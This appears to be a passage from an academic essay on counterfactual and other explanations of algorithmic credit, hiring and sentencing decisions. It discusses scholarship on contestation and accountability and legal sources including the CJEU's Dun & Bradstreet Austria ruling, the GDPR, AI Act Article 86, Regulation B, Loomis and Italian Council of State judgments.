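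In another of Huang and Grote's examples, an employer rejects a man called Kenji. The smallest change that would have got him the job is one more year of experience, but he would also have got it if he were white. Huang and Grote argue that he may base his complaint on his race even if the program's measure of distance makes that a larger change. Any such measure is open to dispute and should not determine what he can complain about. For them, a counterfactual supports a challenge if it changes a feature the employer may not use and the result depends on that feature robustly enough to warrant a review.

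Checking one forbidden feature at a time is not enough either. Suppose a hiring model gives 2 extra points to white applicants and 2 to men, and a black woman falls 3 points short of an interview. She would still have fallen short as a black man or as a white woman, but as a white man she would have passed. If *n* features each have one alternative value, there are

2ⁿ − 1

combinations to check, which is 3 for two features, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten. Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactuals are much less cheap for contestation than they are for recourse. This depends on who does the checking. An employer can run 1,023 altered files through most models in very little time and list the ones that change the result. An applicant who had to request each one would give up long before the end.

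### Explanation hacking

When many counterfactuals are true, a lender can send the applicant whichever one suits the lender best. *Explanation Hacking* (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives this practice its name and argues that recourse explanations are prone to it. Suppose our applicant would have got the loan with $1,500 more in savings, or with the same savings and a different postcode. If the lender mentions only the savings, it avoids an awkward question about postcodes and may gain a customer with more money in her account. Rerunning the model would not expose the omission, because the explanation is true. The explanation also implies that the applicant is the one who has to change, which is misleading if the lender should not have refused her.

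The lender can also choose between explanation methods. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou note that these can give different explanations, so a lender that dislikes one result could try another method. It might also choose explanations for profit. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* considers what would happen if companies made money from explanations through advertising, and uses real credit data to simulate some of the undesirable effects. For instance, a lender might prefer to tell people they need a higher income if a training college pays to advertise next to that advice. The paper suggests that this revenue could persuade more companies to offer explanations but could also conflict with the legal and ethical reasons for having them.

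Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's remedy is for explanations to aim at understanding, so that a person learns why the lender or employer made the decision. Huang and Grote reply that this is not enough to let people contest decisions, because a forbidden feature can change the outcome without being the main reason for it. The black woman who fell 3 points short may have lost 20 points for lack of experience. An honest account of the main reason would mention her experience but not the 4 more points she would have had as a white man. Huang and Grote are right about her case, but an explanation that aimed at understanding would at least make it harder for a lender to choose a reason just because it is convenient.

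### Vredenburgh's argument from self-advocacy

Vredenburgh begins with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest Josef K. and eventually execute him without telling him what he has done. He lacks what she calls informed self-advocacy, which consists of three abilities people should have: to have a say in the rules, to adapt their behaviour to them, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. The second ability corresponds to recourse and the third to contestation. She adds that the second depends on the third, because planning years ahead is rational only if one can be reasonably confident of getting mistakes corrected.

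She argues that people have a right to explanation because self-advocacy is important and under threat, and explanations would protect it better than the alternatives without being too burdensome. Self-advocacy matters most in institutions where some people hold power over others who cannot avoid dealing with them. Opaque models and complicated bureaucracies threaten it there, and her argument applies to both.

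The weakest step is the claim that explanations protect people better than other information would. Behm never received an explanation, and his father built a complaint on the only evidence he had, the red score. Vredenburgh answers that most applicants don't have a father who is a lawyer. Someone else in Behm's place would probably not have complained, because non-experts struggle to see what is wrong with using a particular feature. She makes the same point about employers who check credit scores. A rejected candidate may learn that her score was too low without learning that the employer took it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that this link is doubtful.

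Vredenburgh therefore wants decision-makers to state the rule they applied and their main reasons for it, which she calls a normative explanation. If an employer had told Behm that it rejected people with red scores because they were likely to be rude to customers, he could have responded with his work record. The counterfactual about his test result would have given him no claim to dispute. For a complex model, Vredenburgh would accept a simplified rule that is approximately true. She acknowledges that a false explanation is useless or harmful, so someone would still have to check how accurate the simplified rule was.

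### Whether people can use what they learn

Grote and Paulo published a more sceptical paper in 2025, before Grote's paper with Huang. As Huang and Grote summarise it, people need both statistical literacy and knowledge of the field to interpret algorithmic explanations correctly, and we cannot assume that laypeople have either. Grote and Paulo would rely instead on independent institutions to establish that models are safe, as happens with medicines. *Information That Matters* (2024) notes that what people need from an explanation can depend on their knowledge of AI and the field.

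Counterfactuals may not avoid this objection. Even children learn to think about how things could have gone differently, but a statement can be easy to understand and still be hard to use as evidence. Yaojun would have understood the statement about his diet, but he could not have used it as evidence unless he knew about iron.

Vredenburgh largely accepts the point about knowledge and proposes giving people free access to experts and advocates. She quotes a state senator from Indiana, which automated its welfare eligibility decisions in a pilot programme. People were denied for "failure to cooperate" and did not know what this meant. Before the pilot, they could have phoned a caseworker, who would have told them which signature was missing. Advisers can also see patterns that their clients cannot. If twenty people with the same diagnosis and similar rejections came to one adviser, the adviser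 could suspect the test long before any of them did.

This is a good answer to the objection about knowledge. People go to court without knowing the law of evidence because their lawyers know it, and they still decide whether to appeal and what to reveal about themselves. But someone who contests a decision this way gets most of her control from the adviser. Her own interpretation of the letter, on which Esposito's account relies, may do little more than make her feel that she should ask for help.

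Relying on advisers also creates problems. Pamuk argues that rules requiring the disclosure of technical details mainly empower AI experts from private companies, who become unaccountable intermediaries and can obscure a model as well as evaluate it. A caseworker paid by the lender would have a similar conflict of interest. Vredenburgh expects states and companies to pay for the experts. It would be safer for companies to fund an independent body than to hire the experts themselves. Where a decision hands out benefits and any single refusal matters less, Vredenburgh would also accept AI systems as advisers. That would be much cheaper, but applicants would then depend on a second system whose explanations they could not check.

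### Putting one's own questions to the model

In 2019 Mittelstadt and colleagues called for interactive explanations that would make decisions easier to contest. Huang and Grote propose that the affected person suggest changes to her own file. The institution would run the model on each changed version, up to a fixed number, and report each result. Behm could have asked what would have happened if his test result had been better, and then if he had been of a different race. If a program had chosen the counterfactuals, it might well have told him whether a doctorate would have helped, a question he would not have asked.

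This makes explanation hacking harder, because the employer no longer chooses which changes to report. It also uses facts that only the applicant knows, such as how his illness affected his work. It is closer than a letter to the dialogue Esposito wants, with the advantage that each answer is a test result rather than a persuasive paragraph. The applicant still has to trust the institution to run the right version of the model and report the result honestly.

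The number of questions has to be limited because people could otherwise use the answers to reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information about others. Huang and Grote regret this and suggest setting the limit according to what is at stake. The limit can be severe. With ten suspect features and 20 questions, an applicant could test each feature singly and then 10 of the 45 possible pairs. Those 20 tests would cover about 2 per cent of the 1,023 possible combinations.

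Huang and Grote suggest either starting with the most plausible suspicion or spreading the questions over different kinds of features. Another approach would be to change all ten features in her first question to the values she suspects the model favours. If the model simply adds points for each feature and the result is still a refusal, changing only some of them would not have reversed it either, so she has her answer after one question. If the features interact, that conclusion may be wrong.

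A person contesting a decision also has to know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with unexplained headaches who knows the facts of his own life but not which ones are relevant. A good doctor would ask him the right questions, and a caseworker could do the same for her. The institution could also publish a model card (a short document about the model's performance) and add a list of the features that matter most on average.

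All this costs money and has other drawbacks. People who learn how a model works can adjust their files to suit it, and those who are already well off tend to be better at this. Companies may have to reveal trade secrets, and the charge of a double standard comes up again. Huang and Grote leave open how much of this is acceptable. Karlan and Kugelberg, in *No right to an explanation*, deny that people have such a right in most cases, and Taylor would concentrate on the effects of models on society. Huang and Grote object that these alternatives, like Grote's own earlier proposal, take away the individual's part in the process. That is true, but having a part may not help individuals much if they have no adviser.

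### Evidence on appeals

Huang and Grote's cases cannot settle whether explanations help people to appeal successfully, which is partly an empirical question. Vredenburgh describes a real case in which information about a system did help. The Australian government used an algorithm to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the algorithm spread her yearly income evenly across the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including when she was rightly claiming benefits. After campaigners publicised the method, people were able to correct mistaken debt notices without an explanation of their own case.

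Aisha could not have found this kind of error by checking her raw figures, since the yearly income was correct. A counterfactual about a lower income would not have exposed it either. But Vredenburgh does not report how many people corrected their notices, or how many would have done so anyway because they knew they owed nothing. The episode also involved a simple formula, and a lender cannot explain a neural network's method to the public in a sentence.

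In the workshops by Woodruff and colleagues, people chose among systems that traded accuracy against explanations, appeals or oversight. None of them had a real decision to appeal, so the workshops, like other surveys of opinion, can't replace records of appeals.

Counting appeals can also mislead. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and reverses every wrong refusal that is appealed. The table shows what might happen with no explanation, one that exposes errors, and one that is merely persuasive.

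| | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate | Wrongful refusals corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 10 | 17% | 10% |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 40 | 25 | 63% | 25% |
| Persuasive explanation | 10 | 8 | 80% | 8% |

One explanation reduces appeals by showing people that their refusals were correct, while the other, the persuasive one, discourages nearly everyone from appealing. The persuasive explanation produces the highest success rate among appeals but leads to the fewest corrected mistakes. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to review a sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

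## What courts and legislators require of an explanation

What the law requires lenders to tell people partly determines how many of them appeal and how many appeals succeed. In Europe, the main legal authority on this is now a judgment about a €10-a-month mobile phone contract.

### A phone contract in Vienna

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the EU, arose after a mobile phone company in Austria refused to sign or extend a contract with a woman known in the court papers as CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment firm, had assessed her automatically and found that she could not be relied on to pay.

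CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The firm challenged the order in court, claiming that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her more than it already had. It had sent CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that she could not understand from this how the firm had reached the score, and the court's decision later became final.

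The firm then told her nothing more. When CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the decision, the city replied that the firm had already done enough. She sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the firm had to disclose. The expert listed a minimum:

- the personal data that the firm had used for each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
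- the value that CK had received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data received the same value (for example, whether everyone aged 30 to 39 counted alike)

To let CK check all this, the expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

She had good reason to check, because the information she had seemed to be false. The firm had sent her a score indicating very good credit, but the profile behind the refusal rated her too great a risk for payments of €10 a month. Judging by the firm's letter alone, the phone company had made a mistake. The Vienna court feared that the right to information would be useless if firms could send people incorrect information and nobody could tell, so it asked the Court of Justice in Luxembourg what Article 15 requires.

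### The procedure and principles "actually applied"

When a machine alone makes an important decision about someone, Article 22 of the GDPR gives her the right to express her point of view and contest the decision. The Court of Justice held that the information required by Article 15 exists mainly to let her use these rights, and that they would not fully protect her if she had to object before she could understand the reasons for the decision. It concluded that Article 15 gives her "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. Legal scholars had argued for years about whether this right existed, because the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble.

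The firm must explain concisely and clearly the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, and she must be able to tell which of her data it used. The Court ruled that merely sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this requirement, since neither is concise or intelligible enough. The complexity of a firm's calculations does not excuse it from explaining them.

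CK could not have followed the complete algorithm, although it would have been accurate. "Equal weighting" was easy to follow but does not seem to describe how the firm produced the profile that lost her the contract. The Court held that if equal weighting gave a different result from the actual profile, the firm has to explain the difference.

The Court objected only to complex formulas. A lender that adds half of an applicant's income to twice her balance could probably send her the formula with a sentence about each part. But suppose the lender also subtracts 6 points for balances above $3,000, as our lender did, and tells her only that $2,500 in savings would have been enough. This explanation is true but leaves out a principle that the lender applies. If she then saves $4,000 and the lender refuses her again, she might have a good complaint under European law about the first explanation.

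The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to explain a credit profile by telling CK how far different data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, calls it a good method in *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* and cites Wachter and colleagues in support.

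Lenders should be careful about reading this as approval for a one-sentence counterfactual. The Court left the decision to the Vienna court, and it was discussing whether such information is clear enough. Clear information can still be incomplete. For example, an applicant who reads a sentence about her savings can't tell that the lender also used her income. A table showing the result for several incomes and savings balances would fit the Court's wording better.

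The Court dealt separately with errors in the record. CK can use another part of Article 15 to demand the personal data themselves, including the credit profile that the firm created. Aisha would need this right to find the car payment that ended last year.

### Who may check the explanation

The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify that the explanation is true. The Court of Justice did not answer directly. It said that she can check her data, but it did not adopt the expert's list or give her other people's scores. So although she has a right to a true explanation, she apparently has no right to everything she would need to show that the one she received is false.

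The Court ruled that a firm that wants to withhold information because it contains a trade secret or other people's data must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests involved and decides how much the person may see. It found an Austrian provision incompatible with the GDPR because the provision generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk, without the case-by-case weighing that EU law requires.

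An authority that has the formula and a year of scores can test an explanation in ways that CK cannot, for instance by rerunning her file. The Vienna court proposed such a check, but the Court of Justice mentioned only the weighing of interests, so an authority could comply with the judgment without ever testing whether the explanation is true. CK's own case also gives little reason for confidence in overseers, because more than five years passed between the final Austrian decision and the judgment in Luxembourg without anyone making the firm tell her more.

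### The judgment and Esposito's distinction

The judgment rejects comprehension as the standard. CK does not have to be able to follow how her data produced her score, and a document that would let an expert do so might fail because it is too hard to read. Esposito would presumably welcome this, as well as the judgment's emphasis on suiting the message to the recipient.

She might have more trouble with the rest, because the firm's original answer did rather well by her test. CK responded to it, objected to it, and pursued the dispute for years before two public authorities and three courts. But the answer did not tell CK how the firm had really assessed her. The Court requires an explanation to be true of the processing that took place and to let the recipient understand the reasons for the result. The second requirement resembles the modest understanding of a person who knows what a decision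 depended on but not how the model calculated it. European law therefore supports interpretive control only in the version that depends on faithfulness.

The phrase "principles actually applied" is harder to interpret for a neural network. The expert's list of factors, values and intervals suggests that CK's score came from something like a scorecard, which a firm could describe on one page, but nobody writes principles into a neural network. A court might accept an accurate account of how the network's output changes with each item of data, or it might decide that a simplified model built afterwards describes a different procedure. Since complexity is no excuse, a firm that cannot give any true account of its model should probably not let that model decide alone, though the Court did not go that far.

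### Nine legal experts and four explanations

*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) asked legal experts whether existing tools produce explanations that satisfy the GDPR. The researchers contacted about thirty specialists, nine of whom completed a questionnaire, and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each. In the questionnaire, each expert played the in-house legal adviser of a bank that approves and refuses loans automatically. The researchers trained the bank's model, a random forest that combines many decision trees, on German credit records. It was right about 81.5 per cent of the time.

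The experts considered two refused customers, one correctly rated high-risk by the model and one rated high-risk by mistake. Every expert saw a chart of SHAP values averaged over many customers. Each also saw two of three explanations of the individual refusal: a chart of the customer's own SHAP values, a table of two altered files that the model would have approved, or a pair of rules, one leading to refusal and the other to approval.

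| Explanation | Experts who saw it | Does it let the customer contest the refusal? | Does it let her check that the refusal was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average SHAP values | 9 | Generally no | Generally no |
| Her own SHAP values | 8 | Evenly split | Mostly no |
| Altered files | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | Generally no |
| Pair of rules | 4 | Split between no and undecided | Mixed |

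The altered files are counterfactuals, and they did best on contestation, which fits the Court's suggestion. But most of the experts thought an average customer would not find them clear. One wrote that they would make a customer happy, because she could improve her file and reapply, but would not help her judge the risk of discrimination. Huang and Grote expected the same of advice designed for recourse.

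Another expert wrote that customers who see their own SHAP values "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation". This is correct if contesting means lodging an objection. In the interviews, however, two experts argued strongly that explanations should include a justification, meaning the reasons the decision was lawful. One interviewee observed that most of the explanations lacked the kinds of argument a person would want to make.

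The experts gave nearly the same answers for the customer the model had assessed correctly and the one it had assessed wrongly. They seem to have evaluated each type of explanation in general, rather than whether it would expose a mistake. State and colleagues also designed the scenario on the assumption that the bank was honest and its explanations were true of the model, which CK could not safely have assumed.

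The study had nine participants, and only four for the rules, so it can't establish whether any method complies with the GDPR, and State and colleagues don't claim that it can. They recommend combining general and individual explanations, adding plain text to charts, and letting customers click through to more detail. This might help a bank be both complete and concise, which the Court also demands.

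### Decisions that a person helps to make

CK could rely on Article 22 because it covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect a person in a similarly significant way. A firm may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

In December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. The ruling makes it harder for lenders to avoid these rules by having an employee sign every refusal, and it means that a firm that only supplies scores can owe people like CK an explanation. But if a loan officer really weighs the score against the rest of the file, Article 22 probably does not apply, and the applicant loses the explanation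 that comes with it.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, covers many of these cases. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or choose job applicants, even if a person takes part in the decision.

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions | Solely automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | Those based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with similar effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
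| Who must explain | The organisation responsible for processing the data | The organisation that uses the system |
| What it must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | The system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision |
| Right to contest | Yes, in most cases, with human intervention | None in the article itself |

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it matters mainly when a person takes part in the decision. A bank would have to tell the applicant what part the score played and perhaps also how the loan officer interpreted it. Huang and Grote do not consider such mixed decisions, but applicants will often face them. The duty to explain the "main elements" could be weaker than the duty to explain the principles actually applied. CDBF thinks the judgment in CK's case could guide courts on this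 point.

### When the European rights apply

The GDPR has applied since 2018. The AI Act's timetable is more confusing because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems in July 2026. For credit scoring, recruitment and the other uses covered by Article 86, the rules in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027.

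Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the legislators did not postpone it. Under the amended *Article 113*, the general starting date is still 2 August 2026, so on paper people already have this right.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act may have little effect for now. The provision that defines high-risk systems does not apply until December 2027, so an organisation could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before then. Developers' duty to supply instructions that would help organisations explain a system's output starts on the same date. Under another provision that the European Parliament and Council amended, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market or in use before that date only if their design later changes significantly. A bank that installs a credit model in 2027 and leaves its design alone could perhaps avoid Article 86 for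 as long as it keeps the model. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

Article 22 of the GDPR could also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to clarify that a company may use an automated decision for a contract even if a human could have made it. Companies would then find it easier to argue that automation is "necessary". EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, saw the proposal as weakening a key safeguard. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22.

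The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Society for Computers & Law's detailed summary, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, lists several amendments to the GDPR but none to Article 22. Negotiations will begin once the Parliament agrees its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until the negotiations finish, Article 22 remains as it was when CK relied on it.

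Another part of the Council's position could affect requests for explanations. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), an organisation could treat a request for personal data as excessive if it can show that the requester has an abusive intention, for example if someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. Such a rule should not apply to CK, who had to ask more than once because the firm did not answer properly, but a firm might still try to use it against someone equally persistent.

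### Specific reasons in American credit law

American law also requires lenders to tell the truth, but requires much less explanation. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It cannot just say she failed to meet its internal standards or fell short of the required score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered, and a lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors the system scored.

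The lender does not have to tell the applicant how or why a factor counted against her. The commentary gives the example of "age of automobile", which the lender must disclose if it was a principal reason, even if the applicant does not see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. A European lender that sent her only those three words would probably not have explained its procedure and principles.

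Neither American nor European lenders may use a model's complexity as an excuse for not explaining a decision. The CFPB stated this explicitly for American lenders in its 2022 circular. It added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders who use them must be able to validate their accuracy, which may be impossible for some models.

The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Regulation B did not change, but lenders no longer have federal guidance that they should validate the output of their explanation software, and they may be tempted to trust it without checking.

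### Two secret scores in American courts

Outside credit, Americans have had varied results challenging secret scores under the constitutional right to due process, which limits how public bodies may take away a person's liberty or property.

The Houston school district rated teachers with a program from the software company SAS that estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results. The district wanted to use low scores as grounds for dismissal. SAS kept its formulas and code secret, even from the district. The teachers' union sued, and in 2017 a federal judge in Texas allowed its due process claim to go to trial. Under the precedents he applied, a public employer must explain a teacher's dismissal in enough detail for her to show any error. The teachers had some general information about the method but could not recalculate their scores, so they had no way to find mistakes in the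 data or the code.

A mistake in one teacher's score could also alter everyone else's, because the program compared teachers with each other. The district cited the need to rerun the whole analysis as a reason for not promptly correcting individual scores. A teacher who managed to prove an error might therefore still have kept the wrong score.

The judge did not order SAS to reveal anything. He wrote that if secret algorithms are incompatible with due process, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. The district settled later that year, before trial, and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores as long as the scores remained unverifiable.

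In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reached the opposite result. Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing a traffic officer. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with bar charts from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. The charts showed a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the company behind COMPAS would not disclose how the program weighted its factors.

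The court upheld the sentence, reasoning that the score rested on Loomis's own answers and on public records, so he could check those and point out mistakes. That would have helped him if a clerk had entered the wrong number of arrests, but not if the formula gave arrests too much weight. The court also noted that the judge had other reasons for the sentence and had said he would have imposed it without the score.

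For future cases, the court ruled that a risk score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and that judges must give independent reasons for their sentences. Reports that contain COMPAS scores must also warn judges about the secret weights, the lack of a validation study for Wisconsin's population, and research suggesting that the program may rate too many minority offenders as high-risk. These warnings inform the judge, who is the operator, but Loomis learned nothing more about his score from them. The court itself may not have understood the program well. Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained in a separate opinion that the court's lack of understanding had been a significant problem in the case, yet the court had refused to let the company file a brief.

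The Houston judge asked whether people could verify the result, while the Wisconsin court was satisfied if they could verify the inputs and a human judge had reasons of his own. The role of the score explains this difference better than the stakes do, since the court required less in *Loomis*, where the defendant stood to lose years of his freedom and not just a job. A low score alone could get a teacher fired, while the sentencing judge could set the COMPAS score aside. The outcome in *Loomis* therefore depends on judges being able to ignore a number they have seen, and the evidence on how people use machine advice gives little reason to assume that they can.

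### Italy's requirement that an algorithm be knowable

Italian courts have asked for the most disclosure. After a 2015 school reform, the education ministry used an algorithm to assign thousands of teachers to posts. Some were sent to provinces far from home although the posts they had requested were available, and the ministry could not give them a comprehensible reason. In judgment 2270 of April 2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled in favour of a group of these teachers. It held that the impossibility of understanding how the algorithm had assigned the posts was enough to invalidate the procedure.

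The Council of State thought automation could make large and routine procedures faster and more impartial, but it held that an algorithm used by a public body must be "knowable". People must be able to find out who designed it, how they developed it, how it reaches decisions, what priorities it follows and which data it uses. The administration must also explain the technical formula by translating it into the legal rule behind it, so that both citizens and judges can read it.

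In further judgments that December, the Council of State added that an algorithm must not discriminate or be the only basis for a decision that significantly affects a person. It also rejected secrecy more firmly than the Court of Justice later did. It reasoned that a company supplying software for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency this requires, so it cannot rely on confidentiality.

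The Italian rule comes close to requiring transparency, but it also requires an explanation, since few teachers could read the code. An expert can compare the published legal rule with the code and discover any mismatch. CK could not make such a comparison because she received only the firm's description. However, the teachers were dealing with the state, and it is easier to demand openness from a ministry than from a private credit firm.

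The rule also suited the teachers' case because the algorithm was supposed to apply criteria that officials had already chosen, such as rank and preferred province. If a ministry instead trained a neural network on past transfers and published all its parameters, it would have no legal rule to compare them with unless someone had first decided which criteria the network should apply.

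## Whether control without comprehension is enough for accountability

A ministry that publishes its algorithm and translates it into a legal rule has only explained its procedure. The Italian teachers won because they could also take the ministry to a court that could judge the explanation and throw out the procedure. If accountability requires both the explanation and a court with these powers, we have to ask which of the people involved must comprehend the model.

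### Who has to understand what

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist.

The definition is deliberately narrow. A lender that describes its model on its website has not given an account in this sense, because it addresses nobody in particular and nobody can question it. Bovens therefore treats transparency only as an aid to accountability. He also insists that consequences must be possible, since otherwise the actor is only providing information. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum can impose them. Many audit offices, for example, expose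 waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

Suppose a lender refuses loans with a neural network, and a regulator is the forum. The parts of the definition make different demands:

| Part | What it takes | Must anyone comprehend the network? |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | An organisation that answers for the refusals | No |
| Forum | A regulator with authority over the lender | No |
| Account | A true statement of what the lender did and why | No, but the lender must know what the refusals depend on |
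| Questioning | Someone who can recognise an evasive or false answer | No, but the regulator needs records, access and expert help |
| Judgement | A standard, and the facts about whether the lender met it | Sometimes, if the dispute is about what caused a result |
| Consequences | The power to fine the lender or stop it using the network | No |

The lender has to account for its own conduct, so understanding the network matters less than one might expect. Its staff bought the network, chose the threshold and decided how much testing was enough, and they can explain these choices in ordinary words. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, separates questions about how a model works from questions about how an organisation designed, tested and governs it. A lender can fully answer the second kind without understanding the network. Mittelstadt adds that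 auditors may also need explanations of particular decisions, which nobody can produce afterwards without the right data. A lender that keeps no records of its decisions is therefore hard to hold to account, even if its model is simple.

Judgement is harder. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who says accountability includes "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". If a hospital's network sends an 84-year-old patient home and he dies, an inquiry can learn from documents that the hospital never tested the network on people over 80. But to decide whether this omission led to his death, the inquiry has to know what would have happened if the hospital had tested and corrected the network. Rerunning the network on his file won't show this, because the corrected network does not exist. *Causation in Civil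 Law and the Problems of Transparency in AI* calls transparency indispensable in many civil cases for similar reasons.

### A forum with the power to question

On the view closest to Esposito's, interpretive control is enough as long as the forum can question the actor and impose consequences. Courts often work like this. A judge who has never studied engineering can decide who is liable for a collapsed bridge by hearing rival accounts and seeing which holds up under cross-examination. A company that expects to face such a judge also has a reason to investigate its own model beforehand.

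Esposito supports her view with the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022. Someone who sues for damages usually has to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. Causation is very difficult to prove when the model is opaque. The directive's "presumption of causality" would have let courts assume a link between a company's fault and its system's output, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Esposito read this as giving up on transparency and, in practice, "requiring convincing explanations". Companies would have had to explain that they had done everything necessary to avoid the problem.

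The proposal does fit her view in one respect, because victims would have needed to know less about the model. Matthias Kullas defended it for this reason in cep's *AI Liability*, arguing that changing the burden of proof would put victims on an equal footing with AI providers in court.

But to benefit from the presumption, the victim still had to show that the company had breached a duty, unless the company refused to disclose evidence and the court presumed the breach. She also had to show that the system's output had harmed her, and the breach had to be reasonably likely to have influenced that output. Without a breach, the presumption would not have helped her, however unconvincing the company's explanation. A company could also have rebutted the presumption by proving that its fault made no difference to the output. That is a claim about the model, and a court could easily be wrong if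 it accepted the claim merely because it was convincing.

Accountability also requires people to know that something has happened to them. Ziosi, Mökander and colleagues (2023), in *The EU AI Liability Directive (AILD)*, argue that victims can't bring claims unless they can discover the harm. A woman who never sees a job advertisement because a system showed it mostly to men receives no message to interpret and has no reason to ask for an explanation, which is where Esposito's account begins.

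The directive never became law. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would probably withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among the member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). Governments had shown little interest, and some people doubted the directive was necessary when the EU was already extending its product liability rules to software, as Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* explains. The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

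The new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, also contain presumptions. They cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so they might help the dead patient's family but not someone who was refused a loan. The withdrawal shows that Esposito's view depends on forums having strong powers, which governments may decide not to grant, but it doesn't show that her idea was wrong.

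### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid most of these difficulties by not using opaque models for high-stakes decisions. She argues in a 2019 paper, described in The Next Web's *AI models need to be 'interpretable' rather than just 'explainable'* (2020), that explaining an opaque model leaves people with two systems to check, the model and the explainer. If an explainer agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, one person in ten gets an explanation of a decision the model didn't make.

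Many people accept this risk because they think opaque models are more accurate. Rudin replies that with structured data and meaningful features, such as the contents of a loan file, there is often no significant difference. Her best-known example is an alternative to COMPAS, the program in the *Loomis* case. A learning algorithm found a short list of rules that was about as accurate. It predicts that a person will be arrested again within two years if

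- he is a man aged 18 to 20,
- he or she is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, or
- he or she has more than three earlier offences.

Loomis could have checked such a prediction himself in a few seconds. He could also have seen that the first rule is objectionable because it covers every 19-year-old man whose case comes before the court, including one with no earlier offences. A readable list may still be unfair, but anyone can say why, so a court doesn't need an expert to explain the complaint.

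Rudin also points to a conflict of responsibility, since the companies that profit from opaque models don't necessarily answer for individual predictions. She proposes that organisations be allowed to use such a model only when no transparent one can do the same task. A milder version would require them to report how accurate a transparent model would have been.

Either rule would make accountability easier, but both depend on somebody searching for the transparent model. A company that prefers a secret model won't search hard, so an independent body would have to build the rival model, or at least check that the company had made a serious attempt. Rudin's claim about accuracy is also more convincing for loan files than for X-rays or recorded speech, where the features are pixels or sound waves and neural networks have done far better than short lists of rules. A hospital might therefore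 follow her rule and still use a network that nobody understands.

Robbins would go further and keep machine learning out of every decision that needs an explanation. He argues that an explanation is useful only to people who already know which considerations are acceptable, and that those people could write the considerations into an ordinary program.

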